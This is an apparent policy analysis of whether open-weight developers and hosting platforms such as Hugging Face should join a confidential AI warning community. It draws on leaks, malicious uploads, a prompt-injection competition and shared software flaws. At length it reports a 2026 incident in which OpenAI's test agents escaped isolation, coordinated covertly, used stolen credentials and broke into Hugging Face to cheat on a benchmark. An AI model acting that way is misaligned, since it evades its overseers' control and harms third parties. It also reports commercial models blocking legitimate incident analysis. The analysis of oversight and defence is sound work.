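*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that about 60% of more than 800,000 models on Hugging Face had no description or one without useful information about the model's origin. From a sample of 500, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the remaining descriptions named the immediate parent. Some of the 800,000 were original models with no parent to name, so these figures overstate how much information is missing. Compressed versions are also awkward to find. For *Learning From the Best* (2026),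 researchers had to search names and tags for terms such as "4bit" because Hugging Face had no single marker for compression.

A platform could instead compare the weights themselves, since further training often leaves a model recognisably similar to its parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) presents a method for recovering undeclared relationships this way and tests it on five family trees of seven or nine models each, all starting from models with 3 or 8 billion parameters. A search across millions of models, some of them merged or deliberately disguised, would be much harder.

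Even a complete tree may not make removal effective. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose makers had removed the safety training, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, an average of 2.4 copies per original. One producer's 192 models accounted for roughly 1,800 of the copies, and the other models averaged fewer than two each.

10a Labs concludes that removing an original model doesn't meaningfully reduce its availability. This seems likely for popular models, but the company counted copies and didn't measure downloads before and after a removal. It also relied on an AI classifier without checking a sample by hand. A platform that removed a model before anyone copied it could reduce availability more than the average suggests.

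Three accounts published 52% of the copies, so a platform could reach many of them by working with a few uploaders. Suspending those accounts would be much cruder, because one of them has published more than 26,000 models, most of which have nothing to do with removing safeguards.

### Stopping a service instead of a download

An inference provider can stop serving a model to all its customers at once, add a filter, or close the account of a customer who misuses the model. Unlike most hosting platforms, it can usually identify its customers because it bills them.

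Those customers can switch to another provider that offers the same model, or rent hardware and run it themselves. A warning would therefore protect more people if all the large providers received it together. Amazon and Microsoft could already receive one as members of the Frontier Model Forum, but Fireworks AI is not a member. Providers may also hesitate to withdraw a model that their customers' products depend on, and would probably try a filter first.

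A company that both hosts a model's files and runs the model for users can stop running it while leaving the files available. Hugging Face, for example, lets people try some models on its website. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes a proposal to end that service for GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from the forum 4chan. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was willing to leave the files up if people could no longer use the model in the website's playground or deploy it with one click. That would have made casual use harder without affecting anyone able to run the files themselves.

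### What removal has achieved

Meta released LLaMA, a large language model, in February 2023 and shared the weights only with researchers it approved. The following month, someone posted a download link on 4chan. CyberScoop reported that LLaMA was soon easy to obtain through torrents. Because torrents let users copy files from one another without a central host, no single platform could have stopped the spread.

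Meta sent takedown requests anyway. On 20 March it asked the code-sharing platform GitHub to remove a repository that it said hosted LLaMA or helped people download it. Meta's representative had checked a sample of the repository's copies and believed that most or all of the copies also infringed Meta's rights. GitHub applied the request to the entire network of 403 repositories, according to the published notice from Meta (2023). GitHub could do this quickly because it records which repositories are copies of which, while Hugging Face often lacks such a record for derivative models.

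Vice reported that Delangue also cautioned users against uploading the LLaMA weights. These efforts may have made the model harder to find, but they didn't restore Meta's control over it. In June, two US senators complained to Meta that the leak had made the full model available to anyone, without monitoring or oversight (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

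A copyright complaint is also a poor way to act on a confidential warning. GitHub publishes the takedown notices it receives. If the uploader objects, GitHub restores the files within 10 to 14 days unless the complainant goes to court. Whether copyright protects model weights is also unsettled. A platform that acts under its own content policy avoids these problems.

The leak of a Mistral model called "miqu" in January 2024 is a less useful test, because Mistral didn't ask for its removal. An anonymous user posted the files on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old model. He commented on the Hugging Face page that the uploader "might consider attribution". The files were still there when VentureBeat published its report. In the discussion below his comment, titled *Might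 consider attribution*, a user claimed that people had already converted the files back to a higher-precision format several times. If so, a later removal would have left those conversions in circulation.

Announcing a removal in advance can prompt people to make more copies. In 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai said it would ban models depicting real people, after some users had used such models to make pornography without those people's consent. It gave uploaders a short period before the models disappeared. 404 Media reported that users organised to download the models and upload them to Hugging Face. A platform that receives a warning about a dangerous model would do better to disable access first and explain afterwards.

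### The fake OpenAI release of May 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Someone then copied the model's description almost word for word into a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The repository included instructions to run an extra program, which installed software that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers.

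The security company HiddenLayer found the repository on the afternoon of 7 May and reported it to Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository had reached first place on the platform's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Hugging Face had removed it by the time HiddenLayer last updated its account, early on 8 May, Pacific time. HiddenLayer doesn't give the exact times of upload and removal, but the repository was probably online for about a day or less.

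The download figure is weak evidence of the number of victims. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated it to make the repository look trustworthy. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit the patterns of automatically generated names.

Hugging Face scans every upload, but the repository still reached the top of its list. The program fetched its instructions from a public website after the user started it, so the attackers could change what it did without uploading anything new to Hugging Face. Removing the repository prevented further downloads but didn't help computers that had already run the program. HiddenLayer advised the owners of those computers to wipe them and replace every stored password.

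An earlier warning could have helped. HiddenLayer later found six repositories from 24 April, all under another account, that contained a nearly identical program. Anyone who noticed them at the time could have told Hugging Face what to look for almost two weeks before the fake OpenAI release came to light. A search for exact copies would have missed the later program because its file was slightly different. But both programs fetched their instructions from the same web address, which Hugging Face could have blocked or searched for in new uploads. The search would have had to cover encoded forms of the address, because the later file stored it that way.

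### How to warn users without publishing the flaw

In the earlier example, a flaw lets a malicious web page control an agent built on an open-weight model. If the developer has a corrected version ready, Hugging Face could help deliver it without describing the attack.

The platform could first alert inference providers and other companies that run the model at scale, so that they can install the correction under embargo before others can compare it with the old version. It could then write to the makers of every derivative model it can trace. That message would only need to give the affected version, the replacement and a deadline for switching.

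According to Hugging Face, a developer that has gated its model can also download a report with each user's name, email address and time of request. The developer could use this report to email users and to see who requested access before the correction. If the model was never gated, the developer has no such list of past users. Hugging Face may have records of downloads by people who were logged in, but these wouldn't identify anonymous users.

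A label on the model's page could warn some of the other users. But many companies install models with programs that download them automatically, and the label wouldn't reach those programs. In an older test by Protect AI, programs loaded flagged models without displaying a warning. Hugging Face could try to fix this by having its download software check for a recall notice. Companies can also put a filter between their staff and the platform. JFrog sells one that blocks downloads of models it considers high-risk, so a company could avoid a dangerous version without learning what was wrong with it.

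The warning would have to reach Hugging Face privately too. The platform's ordinary button for reporting a repository opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. The company also has an email address for safety reports, which it gave to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Staff have acted on private reports before. In *Illegal or restricted content*, the staff member no-mad told the owner of a hosted application that a private report had led staff to prohibited images, and offered to restore the page once the owner fixed it. The message didn't identify the complainant, but staff posted it in a discussion on the platform.

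Explaining a removal could still expose a secret. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users have a right to a statement of reasons when a platform moderates their content, as ConductAtlas points out. Hugging Face could perhaps name the rule the upload broke without describing the evidence. Disabling a legitimate model with an undisclosed flaw would be harder to explain safely, because attackers would learn from the restriction itself which model to examine.

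### Where a platform can act first

A warning is most clearly useful to a hosting platform when it concerns a malicious upload, which the platform can remove. OpenAI could complain about the fake Privacy Filter, but only Hugging Face could take it down. The same is true of a poisoned dataset, such as the one that began the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, or an altered model that an attacker substitutes for the genuine one after taking over a developer's account.

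A platform could also act on a warning that someone had uploaded stolen weights to it. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about one terabyte, which takes more than two hours to download at a steady gigabit per second. A platform that disabled access within the first hour could stop most people with ordinary connections from getting a full copy. It would need to know whom to trust, because anyone could falsely claim that a competitor's model was stolen.

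A developer could prepare for a leak by giving Hugging Face a fingerprint of each weight file, a short code that identifies the file without revealing its contents. Hugging Face could then check new uploads against the fingerprints and hold any match for review. Compressing or retraining the model would change the fingerprint, so the check would catch only exact copies. For Hugging Face to catch miqu this way, Mistral would have needed to register the compressed version it gave its customers as well as the original.

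Much of this doesn't require membership in a warning community. HiddenLayer reported what it found, and Hugging Face removed it. Membership would add more when a warning comes before the upload, for instance when a developer discovers a theft before the files appear anywhere, or another company recognises an attacker's methods.

Hugging Face could do less with a warning about a jailbreak, since it can't retrain the model and can offer users little until the developer has a fix. If the warning were about a dangerous ability, Hugging Face might have to decide whether to remove another company's model based on evidence it lacks the expertise to check.

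## Would membership have helped Hugging Face in July 2026?

Membership probably wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, but it couldn't warn anyone about an attack it hadn't noticed. Membership could have helped more in the following week, when the two companies investigated the same agents without realising it.

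The attack grew out of a safety test in which OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, able to carry out long series of actions on a computer by themselves. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models were capable of, and it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Many of the agents found ways to communicate with each other and to reach the internet, and some then broke into Hugging Face to look for anything that would help them cheat on the benchmark.

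*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark scored their answers.

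The agents took fairly little, given how far they got. According to the Hugging Face account quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. The agents also downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's own code.

### Who knew what, and who told whom

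| Date (2026) | What happened | Who told whom |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials on Hugging Face and probed the site | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know |
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allowed to continue | No known warning outside OpenAI |
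| 5–6 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal server | OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server's software |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected and stopped them | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it | Hugging Face told the public |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked whether the attack had affected its data | OpenAI wrote as a customer, unaware of its own role |
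| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests | No known warning outside OpenAI |
| 20 July | The companies compared evidence and found the connection | OpenAI told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | OpenAI told the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood published theirs | Both reports were public |
| 16 September | Reuters reported more of the activity from May | OpenAI had told Hugging Face privately |

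Most of the dates before 21 July come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August, so OpenAI is the main source for what it knew. Nobody outside the company has checked the whole account. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the signs in May and the six days after the attack when OpenAI failed to connect it with its own tests. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from theirs.

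Still, much of what OpenAI admits is embarrassing, which makes it easier to believe. Hugging Face's own disclosure of 16 July also confirms that the company didn't yet know which model the attacker had used.

Several published dates seem to conflict, mostly because they refer to different things. According to the passages in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, dating from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, but puts the time inside its infrastructure at roughly two and a half days. OpenAI dates the first leak from Hugging Face's production systems to 04:38 UTC on 11 July, about 2.4 days before the last recovered action, so the two accounts agree. The earlier actions were probably preparations elsewhere.

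The METR and Redwood report gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July but says the work concentrated on the final week. Sources differ by a day on when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the contact under 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in early August. OpenAI's later report says 17 July, and is probably the better source because it dates the contact to the day after Hugging Face's post.

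### Could a warning have come before the attack?

OpenAI had several chances to notice a problem. On 26 May, agents found six Hugging Face credentials that their owners had accidentally exposed online, and used them to create a repository and run a small application on the platform. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw agents going online without permission. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the activity on Hugging Face that day was connected to the July attack, which came from different research.

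The alert of 27 June led staff to agents that were using an internal server to pass messages. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity made the server unavailable, and OpenAI discovered that the agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the server offline, repaired it and reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July. It restarted the tests the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

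By 6 July OpenAI therefore knew enough to send a general warning that agents under test had taken over one of its servers and were communicating through it. Such a warning would fit the Forum's "capabilities of concern" category, which includes model autonomy. OpenAI's published timelines include the notice to JFrog but none to the Forum's other members, though a confidential notice might not appear in them.

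If Hugging Face had received such a warning on 6 July, it would have had five days before the first leak, but no particular reason to think that the agents would attack it. It might have searched its platform for exposed credentials as a precaution. This would have been useful, because on 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face. Revoking them first could have delayed the attack. It's much harder to say whether it could have prevented the attack, since the agents might have found other credentials, and they also used flaws in Hugging Face's systems that it didn't know about.

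OpenAI could have given a more specific warning only if it had known that its agents were interested in Hugging Face. It had the relevant records from May, but apparently nobody had connected them. The team that saw the unauthorised internet access and the people who handled the server incident in July worked at the same company, and even they didn't have all the information. Adding Hugging Face to an outside exchange would not have solved that problem.

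Better monitoring at OpenAI would have helped Hugging Face more than membership. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the system the company now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim rests on OpenAI's own retrospective test, run after it had improved the system's ability to spot this kind of behaviour. But if the claim is roughly right, OpenAI could have stopped the agents itself, and a warning to Hugging Face would have been a backup in case the agents had already taken something.

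The strongest case for an early warning concerns 13 May, when, according to OpenAI's August report, an agent used an exposed credential to look for a file on Hugging Face. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes later findings by Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, that the agents had also taken over two user accounts and sent unusually formatted files to the company's servers. He and other researchers thought this looked like a search for weaknesses, but they had no evidence that it led to a breach.

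Wiedermann-Moeller said OpenAI missed an opportunity to prevent the July attack when it failed to notice the activity. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called the activity a clear warning sign. Both are probably right about OpenAI, which could have traced the activity to its own agents and changed the tests. It's less clear what a warning community would have added, because OpenAI couldn't report activity it hadn't found, and there is no public sign that Hugging Face noticed the files either.

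Even if Hugging Face had noticed the two hijacked accounts, it would have needed a reason to tell an AI company about them. A platform of its size presumably sees many stolen credentials, and two hijacked accounts wouldn't normally suggest that an AI company had lost control of its tests. If a member reported every incident like this, the others would soon ignore its messages.

### The week after the attack

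Membership could have made a clearer difference from 13 to 20 July, because by then Hugging Face had found the attack and had something to report.

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face told the public that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack and that the company didn't know which model the agent ran on. The company had extracted "indicators of compromise", traces such as server and account names that other organisations can search for in their own records, but the post didn't list them.

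OpenAI read about the attack and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only to find out whether it was among the victims. Hugging Face held traces of the attacker and OpenAI held the records that could have explained them, but the companies didn't make the connection until three days later. By then, OpenAI had found some Hugging Face credentials while investigating the alert about its own network, and it asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and an account on another company's service. OpenAI had just identified that account as storage for the agents' files.

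OpenAI could have recognised the name of its own server immediately. If Hugging Face had that name by 16 July and had sent it to the main AI companies in confidence, OpenAI could have identified its agents four days earlier. The public accounts don't include the date Hugging Face found the name, so the gain might have been smaller, or larger if Hugging Face had it by 13 July.

OpenAI would probably have benefited most. Its agents were still active after the attack on Hugging Face, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI began stopping the tests only that evening (UTC). If a message from Hugging Face had led it to stop them on 16 or 17 July, it might have avoided this second breach. This is a good argument for admitting Hugging Face regardless of what Hugging Face itself would gain, because an existing member could have used a warning that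 only a non-member could send.

Hugging Face would have known sooner whose agents had attacked it, and could have compared its reconstruction with OpenAI's records. Other companies might have benefited too. OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The agents used two of those accounts to store or pass on data. The services and account holders could have heard about this earlier if OpenAI had recognised the attack earlier.

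Hugging Face could have sent such a message without being a member. It wrote in its disclosure that it was already giving feedback to the providers of some commercial models, so it presumably knew whom to contact at those companies. But it had no agreement that they would keep its evidence confidential and compare it with activity from their own tests. The comparison matters more here, because on 17 July OpenAI was asking only about its own data. A membership agreement could require each company to check whether an attack might have come from its own systems.

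Hugging Face might also have had reasons not to share. It had reported the attack to law enforcement, and it had to consider that the attacker could be using a commercial model. A message to all the AI companies might have reached someone under suspicion. That would have helped in this case, because OpenAI hadn't intended the attack and wanted to stop it, but if the attack had been deliberate, the message could have given the attacker time to destroy evidence.

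OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and told the public the next day, despite the legal risk. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it wasn't clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, and Schneier asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under US computer crime law. The risk of such charges could discourage another company from admitting responsibility. OpenAI's disclosure is only weak evidence of what companies generally do, because Hugging Face already had the name of OpenAI's server and would probably have worked out the rest.

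### When commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face also had a problem unrelated to warnings. It first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events using leading commercial AI models on their providers' servers. The log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

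Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own machines. It says that AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also let Hugging Face avoid sending the attacker's data, or the credentials mentioned in it, to another company. Hugging Face advised other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to test it before an attack. It didn't take the episode as an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

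By the time OpenAI got in touch about its role, Hugging Face had begun containing the attack and reconstructing what had happened. OpenAI then admitted the company to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work. Hugging Face got this access directly from OpenAI, without joining the Forum.

This kind of access to a capable model would probably have helped Hugging Face more than any warning OpenAI could have sent before the attack. A defender can use the model against any attacker, including one that nobody else has noticed, and can search its own systems for flaws beforehand. The agents in July exploited flaws that Hugging Face didn't know about, and the company might have found some of them first with a similar model.

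That last possibility is speculative. An internal research model, which outsiders couldn't have used, carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was commercially available, repeated at least one of that model's methods, but this doesn't establish that it could have found the flaw by itself. The refusals also seem to have done Hugging Face relatively little harm. The company doesn't say how long it spent on the commercial models before switching, and GLM-5.2 was good enough to finish the analysis. A smaller company without the hardware to run such a model would have been in more trouble.

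Better access to commercial models also would not have told Hugging Face who was responsible. A model could find OpenAI's server name in the log, but OpenAI's staff still had to confirm what their agents had done. Access would have helped most before and during the attack, and exchanging evidence would have helped most afterwards.

### How much the public learned

OpenAI's first public account, on 21 July, omitted many details. Three days later, neither company had given the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions and said the company was still investigating. A spokesperson promised a public technical report after the review. OpenAI published it on 26 August, 36 days after the first disclosure.

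Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said publicly that he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm. But in a statement that OpenAI included in its post, he said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and called for open collaboration. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's technical account, which appeared in late July.

Other platforms could have used the details during those five weeks, especially the traces to search for. A confidential exchange could have provided them before OpenAI was ready to publish. It would also have had to carry corrections, because both companies' understanding changed. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face softened its description of what the agents had been looking for, and that OpenAI later added the four accounts on other services.

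Delangue's statement also leaves some doubt about how well Hugging Face would fit into a confidential group. The company might accept a short embargo while others protect themselves, but it would probably object to keeping the main findings from the public indefinitely.

### The same pattern at RubyGems

Researchers have linked OpenAI's agents to an attack on RubyGems, a public repository of packages for the Ruby programming language. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents scoped out Hugging Face* reports that the attack happened around the same time as the probing of Hugging Face in May. Researchers also found that agents had taken over a disused German wiki to communicate with one another.

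Reuters reported that OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after outsiders made them public. There are too few cases, and too little public information about RubyGems, to show how often this happens. But in these cases, as in the attack on Hugging Face, people outside OpenAI found important evidence before the company recognised what its agents were doing.

This makes reports from affected platforms to AI developers look more valuable than warnings from developers to everyone else, which people usually think of first. Admitting Hugging Face would open one channel for these reports, but RubyGems and the wiki have little reason to join a group for AI companies. Developers would still need a way to receive evidence from organisations outside any warning community, and staff to check it against the developers' own tests.

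## What is lost if these firms are left out?

Leaving open-weight developers and hosting platforms out of a warning community does the most harm when a flaw affects many companies' systems, or when one of these firms holds the evidence. Their absence matters least when the warning concerns a dangerous ability in weights that are already public, because hardly anyone who received it could do much about it.

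### They serve users whom closed companies can't reach

When OpenAI or Google fixes a closed model, the fix doesn't help people who run another developer's open-weight model. Some of these people work for very large companies. AT&T runs about 40% of its AI workload on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026). Digital Realty, which operates data centres, built its internal chat tool on open-weight models and keeps customer data out of external closed ones. Shrivastava points out in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (2026) that a company that runs a model on its own machines also takes over responsibility for security and updates.

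Estimates of how much people use open-weight models vary because they count different things:

- Databricks runs a gateway, a service through which businesses can reach many models. Open-weight models' share of the tokens sent to models that Databricks hosts rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in early November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). It had been about 33% in September, before OpenAI's price cuts.
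- Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives 36% of tokens on Vercel's own gateway in July, but only 8.6% of spending. It counts just four open-weight developers, all Chinese. Infostart's figure for August is 56% of tokens.
- Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts open-source models at 19% of enterprise usage, up from 11% a year earlier, and 4% of spending. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, which sells closed models.

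Token counts make open-weight models look more popular than they are, because companies often use these models for coding agents, which process a lot of text per task. Closed models still receive more requests on the OpenRouter platform, according to Shrivastava. He also describes a Mozilla survey of more than 1,410 developers, 79% of whom used open models somewhere in their work. But IT Brew's *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* found that these models were far from the norm in companies, except in some niches, and that they were more popular in highly regulated industries. It seems safe to say that open-weight models now do a substantial minority of business AI work, and that this share grew quickly in 2026.

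The gateway figures mostly cover the users who are easiest to protect. If Databricks learns of a flaw in an open-weight model and adds a filter, companies that reach the model through Databricks don't need to hear about the flaw. People who run the weights themselves are the hardest to protect, and the gateway figures don't include them.

Most of this use doesn't involve Mistral or Meta either. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Of the new derivative models in February, 69% were based on Alibaba's Qwen family, 11% on Meta's Llama and 4% on all European models combined. Automated downloads inflate these counts, and a company that downloads a model once and runs it on a thousand machines counts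 only once, but the gap is too wide for these errors to explain.

Admitting Mistral would therefore protect Mistral's users, who are a small share of open-weight model users. Hugging Face, by contrast, distributes Qwen and DeepSeek models as well as Llama and Mistral ones. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads, so notices on a few hundred pages could cover a large share of new downloads.

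The rest would be harder. Independent developers' models made up 39% of downloads in 2025, and many of these developers compress or adapt other people's models to run on ordinary computers. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* cites a Hugging Face count of more than 151,000 Qwen derivatives, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026. No vetted group could admit everyone who makes these models, but the platform can at least send them a message.

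### Open and closed models can share a flaw

The evidence suggests that many attacks, though by no means all, work on more than one model. Closed companies would therefore lose more by leaving other firms out than they would if each flaw affected only a single model.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the best recent test, a competition with 464 participants. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Participants had to make an agent do something harmful, and in nearly all of the 41 scenarios the agent's final answer also had to hide this from the user. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 open and closed models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both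 closed models.

Some strategies worked on several families of models and in 21 of the scenarios. In an earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), successful attacks also transferred readily between models. Dziemian and colleagues warn that their participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may exaggerate how often attacks transfer. Participants also knew more about their targets than a real attacker usually would. The results are good evidence that some methods transfer, but weaker evidence of how often this happens outside a competition.

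The competition also turned up 95 attacks on Qwen that didn't work on any closed model. The researchers published those 95 and kept most of the others private. They gave each partner company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave all the attacks to the British and American government institutes, AISI and CAISI. They name OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta as partners, but not Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

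This was a reasonable way to limit the harm from publishing, and the researchers offer to run the full set of tests for others on request. But some closed companies received private information about flaws in competitors' open-weight models, while Qwen's users had attacks on their model published. An exchange restricted to closed companies could easily have the same result.

The software that runs the models can have flaws too, and companies share much of it. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes a flaw in Meta's Llama Stack that could let an attacker run code on the server. Meta quickly fixed it after Oligo reported it. Oligo then found nearly the same flaw in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and in two widely used open-source programs, vLLM and SGLang. Programmers had copied it along with code from one another's projects. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowMQ* adds Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve to the affected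 software.

Companies that build closed models also use this software. Expert Insights' *Several Top AI Frameworks Hit By Copy-and-Paste Vulnerability* lists xAI and Google Cloud among SGLang's users.

If Meta had passed Oligo's report to the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft would have had a reason to check its own program, but NVIDIA and the maintainers of vLLM and SGLang would have heard nothing, because they aren't members. Admitting Mistral or Hugging Face wouldn't have directly changed that. For flaws of this kind, the maintainers of shared software matter more than most model developers do. NVIDIA and vLLM belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, so its proposed exchange might reach them sooner than the Forum's.

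### They see some problems first

Outside researchers usually report a flaw to the company whose product they tested. Oligo wrote to Meta, and HiddenLayer wrote to Hugging Face about the fake OpenAI release. Anyone can study an open-weight model on their own computer for as long as they like, so a researcher may well find a method of attack that also works on closed models. If the model is Mistral's, the report will probably go to Mistral, which has no agreement with the Forum's members to share such reports.

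Hugging Face receives different evidence. It sees malicious files when people upload them, and accounts that impersonate well-known developers. It also held the traces of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 before OpenAI understood what those agents had done. The platform could tell a developer how quickly people were publishing versions of a new model with the safeguards removed. OpenAI and Google could also use that information, since they have published open weights themselves.

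Open-weight developers know much less about misuse, because neither they nor Hugging Face can see what people do with downloaded copies. Inference providers such as Fireworks AI can see more misuse if they monitor their customers' requests. A warning community would learn more about how criminals use open-weight models by inviting those providers than by inviting more developers.

More senders would also mean more messages. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a vague mandate can overwhelm members with reports that lack context or priority, so it keeps its agreement narrow. A platform with millions of uploads, such as Hugging Face, could easily cause that problem. It would have to limit what it sends, for instance by reporting only attacks that impersonate a member or appear to come from a member's systems.

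### Could other channels do the job?

A company can warn the public without being a member. A public advisory reaches every user who looks for it, including people whom no vetted group would admit. It works well once a fix exists, as with Meta's repair of Llama Stack, but an advisory published before then alerts attackers and defenders at the same time.

Vulnerability databases give each known software flaw a number and list the affected products. Many companies search them automatically, which makes them useful for flaws in software such as vLLM. But the entry for a flaw in Llama Stack gave companies running vLLM no obvious reason to check their systems, although vLLM contained nearly the same mistake. Such lists are also poorly suited to jailbreaks that work to varying degrees on dozens of models, and to derivative models with new names.

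Many countries have a national response team that passes on warnings about cyberattacks and can help several companies prepare a fix in secret. France's team could warn Mistral or Hugging Face without asking the Forum. This would suit warnings about stolen passwords, attackers' server addresses and flaws in shared software. A response team would probably find it harder to judge a new jailbreak or a test result about biological weapons. AISI and CAISI have more expertise in these areas, and they already hold the full results of the prompt injection competition. But governments may hesitate to send such material to developers in rival countries, who make the most widely used open-weight models.

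Companies can also contact one another directly, as OpenAI did in July when it told JFrog about the flaw in its server software. For a problem with one known victim, a direct message is as good as a warning community and probably faster. It fails when the sender doesn't know who else is affected. Competitors may also worry about competition law, which limits what they can tell each other. The Forum says it built legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust rules, and two companies exchanging emails don't have those.

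Together, these channels provide much of what membership would, especially for ordinary software flaws and malicious uploads. They help least with a jailbreak or attack method that affects many models and has no fix yet.

### What the law makes developers report

Regulators could in principle fill this gap by collecting reports and warning everyone affected. The European Union, California and New York have written reporting rules for developers of advanced models, but the reports go to public authorities.

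| Rule | Which developers | What they must report, and how fast | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", including open-weight models | Serious incidents, without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories with such models | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | The same |
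| California's SB 53 | Those that train models with more than 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | A state office |

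The EU AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to tell companies that build on a model about its abilities and limits. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from both requirements unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

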